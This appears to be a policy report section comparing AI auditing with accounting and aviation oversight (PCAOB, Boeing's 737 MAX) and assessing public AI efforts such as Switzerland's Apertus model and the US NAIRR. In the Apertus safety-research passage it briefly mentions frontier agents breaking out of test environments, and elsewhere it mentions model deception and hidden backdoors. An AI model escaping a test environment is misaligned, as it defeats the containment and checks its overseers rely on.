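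Inspection seems to improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries whose governments had refused to let the American inspectors in. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls or doubts about its survival. The countries differed in other ways, but the result suggests that auditors are more careful when an expert may check their files.

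The revolving door has also damaged the board. KPMG, one of the four biggest audit firms, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on training exams. An AI auditor could similarly cheat if it learned which of its tests the government planned to repeat.

The levy has not protected the board from politics, because the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but Senate rules kept the plan out of that year's budget bill. The SEC then cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to about $362 million. It also cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, which brought their salaries close to the top of the SEC's own pay scale. Lower pay for members may do little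 harm to inspections, since members do not carry them out, but losing experienced inspectors would matter more.

### What went wrong at Boeing

American aviation delegates more to industry than accounting does. The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of the company's designs on the government's behalf. At Boeing, these employees worked in a special unit, but Boeing paid and managed them.

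Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave it false readings. After an inquiry, the House transportation committee concluded in September 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much to Boeing and had failed in its own oversight.

The committee found that important FAA officials did not realise Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. Boeing's own 2016 survey may help to explain why. Of the delegated staff who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried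 about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA was also outnumbered, with about 45 people in the office that supervised Boeing and about 1,500 in Boeing's delegated unit. FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own specialists, so hiring more of them would not have been enough. The committee described two cases in which managers accepted Boeing's position against their specialists' advice, one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables and the other about protecting the 787 from lightning.

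After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The agency's experts had estimated the danger reasonably well, but their managers misjudged how long they could wait for the fix.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because Boeing's delegates were its own employees, while a licensed AI auditor would work for a separate organisation. That should reduce the pressure on individuals, but it doesn't address the problem of a supervisor who fails to understand the technology. Congress responded partly by seeking to bring expertise back into government. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers chose as delegates and authorised money for more engineers and specialists in how pilots respond to machines.

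### How many public specialists delegation needs

Supporters of licensing are right that it reduces the number of specialists the government needs. Suppose that auditing each of five frontier developers takes 20 outside specialists, or 100 in all. If the government repeated a tenth of their work, it would need ten people. It might need another 15 to assess licence applicants, read reports and keep up with new methods. On these assumptions, delegation would cut the public team from 100 specialists to 25. That is still almost as many people as the US centre now has, and the centre has other work to do.

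Those 25 would have to be very good, because noticing that a competent auditor chose the wrong test is harder than running an established one. The centre could not withdraw a licence for obsolete methods unless its staff knew the current ones, which change every few months. The accounting board meets this need by hiring experienced auditors at salaries that the US centre cannot pay under present law.

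The public team also needs access to the models. Under the draft act, the auditor would be entitled to the company's materials, but the centre's own testing would apparently remain voluntary. If the auditor's report looked wrong, the centre might have to judge it without examining the model. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it can demand access.

Private auditors such as METR also recruit from the same small pool of specialists as governments. Some governments already rely on METR. Britain's AI Security Institute is among its donors, and the EU's AI Office pays it for advice on assessing loss of control. This is a sensible way to get knowledge quickly, but it would become a problem if a regulator needed METR's help to judge METR's audits.

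The better argument for delegation is therefore that it lets a capable public team cover more work, but it is a poor substitute for such a team. A government that can hire only a handful of specialists might do better to test the few most advanced models directly than to supervise several private organisations that know more than it does.

### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor has reason to please the company that hires it. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. An AI auditor would have so few possible clients that it could hardly risk offending one. Developers could also look for the most lenient licensed auditor.

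METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But it depends on the companies for access and uses large amounts of free computing on their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that these staff would meet the independence rules for accountants.

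*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, said METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR's work has since grown, but Gyges's point about authority still holds. Publishing the limits of its access helps readers judge how far to trust a report, but it does not get METR access that a company has refused.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign of its independence, but a company that might one day be worth billions to its client should not be that client's only auditor.

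Accounting rules reduce auditors' conflict of interest but do not remove it, because the company being audited still pays. Since 2002, a listed company's independent directors, not its managers, have hired its auditor. The auditor cannot sell the company most other services, and the partner in charge of the audit must change every five years.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the environmental regulator changed this system for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year it also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors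 were 80% less likely than auditors under the existing system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

A government could copy most of this by collecting a levy from developers and assigning licensed auditors itself. Random assignment would be harder in AI, where only a few organisations can do the work and each knows different methods. Checking an auditor's judgement about deception would also be harder than checking a reading of chimney smoke. Somebody would have to repeat part of the audit, and that person would need to work for the government or for an organisation the government could judge. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

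## Publicly funded AI models and computing

Public testers, regulators and auditors mostly work on models that companies own, but governments can also pay for their own AI. Public AI means models, computing or data that exist for public purposes and don't need to earn revenue. One of the largest examples is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and a national computing centre released in September 2025. The United States has concentrated on giving researchers access to computers through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. The government announced an operations centre for NAIRR in September 2026.

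### The case for AI without a business model

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) is one of the fullest arguments for public AI. Sitaraman is a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Pascal worked in the White House for seven years. They describe AI as a supply chain with four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Under their "public option", the government would own and run parts of this chain alongside private companies. It would build data centres, train models in them, organise public data for training and hire many more specialists.

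They first argue that companies neglect unprofitable work. Technology companies have spent billions of dollars choosing which videos and advertisements people see, while far less effort has gone into improving veterans' benefits. Companies also neglect small languages because few customers speak them. According to the Economic Security Project, an American advocacy group, Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman of Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, want public AI to widen access to voice data in more languages.

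Sitaraman and Pascal also expect public AI to improve safety research. AI companies do some of this research, and pay some safety researchers several times a government salary. But a company has little reason to fund research that would mainly help its rivals or delay its own product, and it can keep its results private.

The second argument is independence from suppliers. Sitaraman and Pascal point to Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine relied on in its war with Russia, and ask whether one person should be able to undermine a government's policy in a major conflict. A supplier without competitors can also raise its prices. A government that could do the work itself would have a stronger position in negotiations, even if it seldom did the work, but only if the public alternative were good enough to switch to.

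Finally, they argue that "public capacity requires people". The US government has long contracted out technical work, often at high rates and with uneven results. Staff who build AI systems would also be better at judging what companies offer. Harvard's Ash Center similarly recommends recruiting technical staff and training existing civil servants so that agencies outsource less. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), makes this case for Apertus, because few students anywhere get to work on a modern AI model.

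Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure, was unimpressed by Sitaraman and Pascal's paper. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) complained that papers on the government's role in AI are often full of misunderstandings and ideas that are six months out of date. His warning reasonably applies to public projects too, and is a reason for governments to employ people who have recently built AI systems.

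Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* describes a later paper in which Sitaraman and Karun Parek examine programmes in nine countries and identify four approaches to public AI: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, state-corporate fusion and public options. Apertus seems closest to a public option, because public institutions trained it on a public machine.

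### How Switzerland built Apertus

EPFL in Lausanne, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano developed Apertus. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists 102 people: a core team of 17, 70 other contributors, 12 advisers and three leaders. Most worked at EPFL or ETH Zurich, and two of the advisers came from a law firm. Many presumably had other research to do, so probably far fewer worked on Apertus full-time.

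The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and the smaller one has 8 billion. Both learned from 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb estimates the computing operations in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The team's more detailed estimate for the larger model is 6.74 × 10²⁴, about two-thirds of the threshold at which the EU's stricter rules usually apply.

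The team trained the model on Alps, a public supercomputer with 10,752 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The larger model used up to 4,096 of them. At the team's best reported speed, those chips would have processed the 15 trillion tokens in about 59 days, but the work took several months. Slow file storage and a fault in Nvidia's software made the speed erratic, and an operating system error crashed some machines. The team now thinks it could repeat the training in about 90 days, allowing for interruptions.

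The main run used about 6 million GPU hours, not counting failures and downtime. EPFL's *Apertus* puts the total investment in Apertus and related models at more than 10 million GPU hours, plus money from the board that oversees the two universities. If renting one GPU cost $3 an hour, the main run would have cost about $18 million and 10 million hours about $30 million, excluding salaries. The $30 million is slightly more than the Trump administration requested for its AI testing centre for fiscal 2027.

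There is also a cost to other scientists. Alps could supply about 94 million GPU hours in a year if every chip ran constantly, so 10 million hours is roughly a tenth of a year's capacity. That seems affordable for a national project, but a climate scientist waiting for the same machine might disagree. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledges that people argue about how to share the machine, according to Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

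### What the model could learn from

Apertus is "fully open", meaning that its makers published the weights, the training code, the scripts that reproduce the training data, and copies of the model saved at different points in training. Most models that people call open are only open-weight, so outsiders cannot see their training data.

The team used only openly available data and excluded material from websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Owners opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs may collect. Many had opted out only after their sites were included in earlier collections of web pages, so the team applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to those older collections too. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

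Language models are normally trained to predict every token in a text. To stop Apertus from repeating copyrighted passages, the team trained it to predict only some of the tokens, so it was never trained to reproduce a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this largely prevented word-for-word copying, even of texts repeated 128 times in training.

About 40% of the data was in languages other than English. It covered 1,811 languages, but that count doesn't measure how many the model can use. The later training, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions, covered 149 languages. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages but one with few speakers, was among the languages that received special attention.

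These rules make Apertus useful to regulators as well as users. Apertus is evidence that honouring opt-outs is practical on a large scale, which a company facing the EU's copyright requirements might dispute. It is weaker evidence that a company could follow the same rules without making its product worse.

### How it compared with other models

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested Apertus against other models that anyone could download. The table compares the larger version of Apertus with three of them, after all four had been trained to follow instructions. OLMo 2, from the American nonprofit Ai2, is fully open. Meta's Llama 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 are open-weight models from 2024. All figures are percentages.

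| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, in English | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, in many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Programming, ten attempts | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Difficult mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |

Apertus was among the best fully open models, particularly in languages other than English. But it trailed older open-weight models of similar size on every test in the table, even the one about Switzerland that its own team had written. The Swiss AI Initiative's website, *Apertus*, describes the model as "competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale", but that is true only in comparison with fully open models or on particular tests.

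The data rules explain some of the gap. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a public programme that has adapted Apertus, told Ibrahim that true openness means giving up some data, which affects performance. Training methods also matter, and the Apertus team had not yet used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which had improved most of the other models at mathematics and programming. Openness alone cannot explain the results, because OLMo 2, which was also fully open and less than half the size of Apertus, did better in English and mathematics.

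### Version 1.5 and the gap in late 2026

In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which accepts images and audio, reasons better and is better at using other software. It is an improved version of the first model, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026). A set of 16 small models for cheaper hardware had come out in June. A team member said in an interview with ti8m, a Swiss software company, that version 2.0 is due in 2027 and that the team plans two releases a year. At the time of the interview, the model's training data ended in spring 2024.

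There seems to be no direct test of Apertus 1.5 against the best open models of late 2026, but the first version's lag can be roughly estimated. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses the model, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to ten months in hacking. If the overall gap was similar when Apertus came out, the first version was roughly 14 to 18 months behind the best open-weight models.

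Apertus probably remains more than a year behind them. Version 1.5 closed some of the gap, but other developers have also released better models since. The gap is probably widest for AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps. Damiano Binaghi, head of deep learning at Artificialy, likes Apertus but told Ibrahim that it was not as good as other open-weight models for agents.

That weakness also limits the value of Apertus for safety research. Outside researchers can study copies of it saved during training to see when a behaviour appeared, which they cannot do with a company's frontier model. But the behaviour that worries governments most, such as agents breaking out of test environments, comes from much more capable models. Apertus is better suited to questions that do not depend on the newest abilities, such as how a model memorises text.

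### Who uses it

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person can download a model repeatedly without using it. Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. There could be more deployments, since nobody has to report running the model.

The clearest public use of Apertus is in Ticino, the Italian-speaking canton in southern Switzerland, which translates administrative documents with an adapted version. Its migration office handles personal papers in several languages and needs to keep them private, so a model the canton can run on its own computers suits it. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Researchers at EPFL have used Apertus as one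 basis for medical models.

Other organisations have been less satisfied. Liip, a Zurich software agency, tried Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city. Version 1.5 gave more useful answers and more readily indicated when it lacked information. But its answers still strayed too often from the documents it had been given, and Liip considers sticking to those documents the most important test. Liip had not used the model for any client. Some mistakes came from the surrounding software, such as when the search system supplied an outdated source for Zurich's population.

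Both accounts come from companies with their own interests. Artificialy sells services based on Apertus, so it has a reason to praise the model, though it also volunteered the model's weaknesses. Together, the accounts suggest that there is demand, but only for a narrow range of uses. A model like Apertus is well suited to translating sensitive documents, but a public chatbot probably needs a better model.

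A public developer also has less opportunity than a company to learn from its users. Since September 2026, the Apertus team has received voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss privacy company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). Lia Rumantscha, the main Romansh language organisation, said its translation system had contributed to a marked improvement in Apertus's Romansh, according to Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha* (2026). A commercial developer would have had little reason to work on a language with so few speakers.

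### Shared computers for American researchers

NAIRR instead lets researchers apply for computing time, data, models or training for projects they propose, so the government doesn't have to choose one model to build. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, leads it.

Since 2024 the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and thousands of researchers and students, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026). More than 25 companies and nonprofits take part. The new operations centre will run the website through which researchers get access, oversee the organisations that supply computers and data, train users and collect their feedback. It will also move suitable parts of the pilot into a permanent national system. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will operate the centre with the Texas Advanced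 Computing Center.

The centre should make NAIRR easier to use, but none of these tasks adds computers. The pilot's results are also hard to judge from the number of projects, because one project may need a few hours of computing and another several million. Jamison's figures do not cover total capacity or the applications that NAIRR refused, so they cannot show how much of the demand it meets. NSF could settle this by publishing the hours that researchers requested and received.

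A second programme will pay for regional computing. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which will bring together state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. NSF will support ten hubs at first and encourage them to connect to national resources, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

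If the first ten hubs shared all the money equally, each would get $10 million. At $3 an hour, that would buy about 3.3 million GPU hours, a little over half of what Apertus's main training run used, and the hubs also have to train people. Local partners may add money, but the hubs look better suited to many modest projects, which may be what most researchers need, than to training a large model.

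A university that loses a grant may have no paid researchers left to use the computing time it won. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House promised $5 billion for AI in science in July 2026, but that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Members of Congress were also asking why NSF had held up nearly $1 billion in grants.

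### Whether the money is well spent

A public model ages quickly, so a government that trains one and stops will soon own something few people want. Magnolfi called two years "enormous in a sector that advances every three months". But Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and that its purpose is to provide a trustworthy foundation for others to build on.

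The evidence partly supports this reply. Ticino did not need the world's best model to translate its documents, and version 1.5 will translate just as well after a company releases a better model. Researchers can also keep using the published data and code after the model is out of date. But the reply does not hold for a government that wants independence from suppliers in defence or cybersecurity, where an opponent may be using the best model available.

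The cost of keeping up is the harder problem. A small rich country can afford a training run of around $20 million every year or two, but the resulting model would be well behind the frontier. Sitaraman and Pascal doubted that even the $455 million requested for an AI programme at the US Energy Department would be enough to meet the programme's aims. Governments would probably do better to fund a modest model regularly than an ambitious one once, because regular work also keeps the team together.

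### Dependence on companies

Sitaraman and Pascal do not consider NAIRR "truly public" because it relies on the dominant AI companies to contribute computing and other resources. A company that gives researchers free computing time can withdraw it, and may gain customers who have learned to use its products. Researchers might also hesitate to publish something unwelcome about the company that supplied their computing.

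Donations let the pilot start at once, whereas a government can take years to buy and install a supercomputer. Having two universities run the operations centre should also give the companies less control over who gets access. But the pilot would still lose the companies' computers if they withdrew them. Using public machines for long projects and private ones for extra capacity would reduce this risk.

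Alps shows that a publicly owned machine can train a large model. Switzerland now controls the data, the code and the model, but it still depends on foreign companies for the hardware. The chips come from Nvidia, and the team needed help from its industrial partners to fix some of the faults that slowed training. Most users get the finished model through Hugging Face, an American company. Sitaraman and Pascal say that hardware markets are monopolies or close to it, and a country the size of Switzerland can do very little about that.

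### Political control

A government that pays for AI can also interfere with it. Kovac describes a proposed rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, choose which American research proposals get federal money. Thousands of scientists have objected. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, replied that too few proposals aim at groundbreaking ideas and that the National Science Foundation would continue to judge them on merit. If appointees also gained influence over who gets public computing time, they could favour research that suited the administration without changing any AI model.

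Sitaraman and Pascal expect public AI to be more accountable than private AI, because Congress, the courts and the press can examine it. Their scrutiny depends on how much the government publishes, and the administration's decision to stop its own testing centre from publishing assessments is discouraging.

For models, full openness is a better protection. The Apertus team wrote a charter of principles for how the model should behave and trained it to reflect Swiss constitutional values on controversial subjects. That is a political choice, and some people will dislike the results, but they can read the charter, test the model and compare it with later versions. If a future government demanded changes, anyone could keep using the old version, because the licence allows it and copies are already on thousands of computers. But openness could not stop a government from ending funding for the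 next version.

### Whether to adapt an existing model

The most practical objection to training a new model is that a government could adapt a good open-weight one instead, which costs far less and would often give a better result. In the Apertus team's own tests, Llama and Qwen scored higher than Apertus on knowledge of Switzerland, even without being adapted to the country. A town that wants to use AI to answer residents' questions should therefore usually start with the best model it can download and run on its own computers, which also keeps the data private.

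That approach still leaves the government with a model whose origins it cannot check. AI Singapore's SEA-LION project, which produces models for Southeast Asian languages, has adapted both Apertus and other developers' models. It chose Apertus for one version because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what a model learned from. An agency worried about copyright or hidden backdoors has a similar reason to choose Apertus. The agency could also adapt OLMo 2, which is just as open. OLMo 2 did better in English, but Apertus did slightly better across many languages and clearly better on Switzerland.

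A supplier of open-weight models may also stop releasing them. A government can keep the version it has downloaded, but that version will become outdated, as Apertus will. Supporting one or two fully open public models, perhaps shared among several countries, would be reasonable insurance against this. Training a separate model in every country would be wasteful.

The other reason to build a model is to train the people who build it. Engineers who adapt a finished model learn a good deal about data and testing, but not how to choose 15 trillion tokens of training data or why a training run slows down partway through. A regulator needs people with this knowledge when it asks a company for its training records. However, most of the Apertus team work at universities, so public bodies benefit only if they can recruit some of them.
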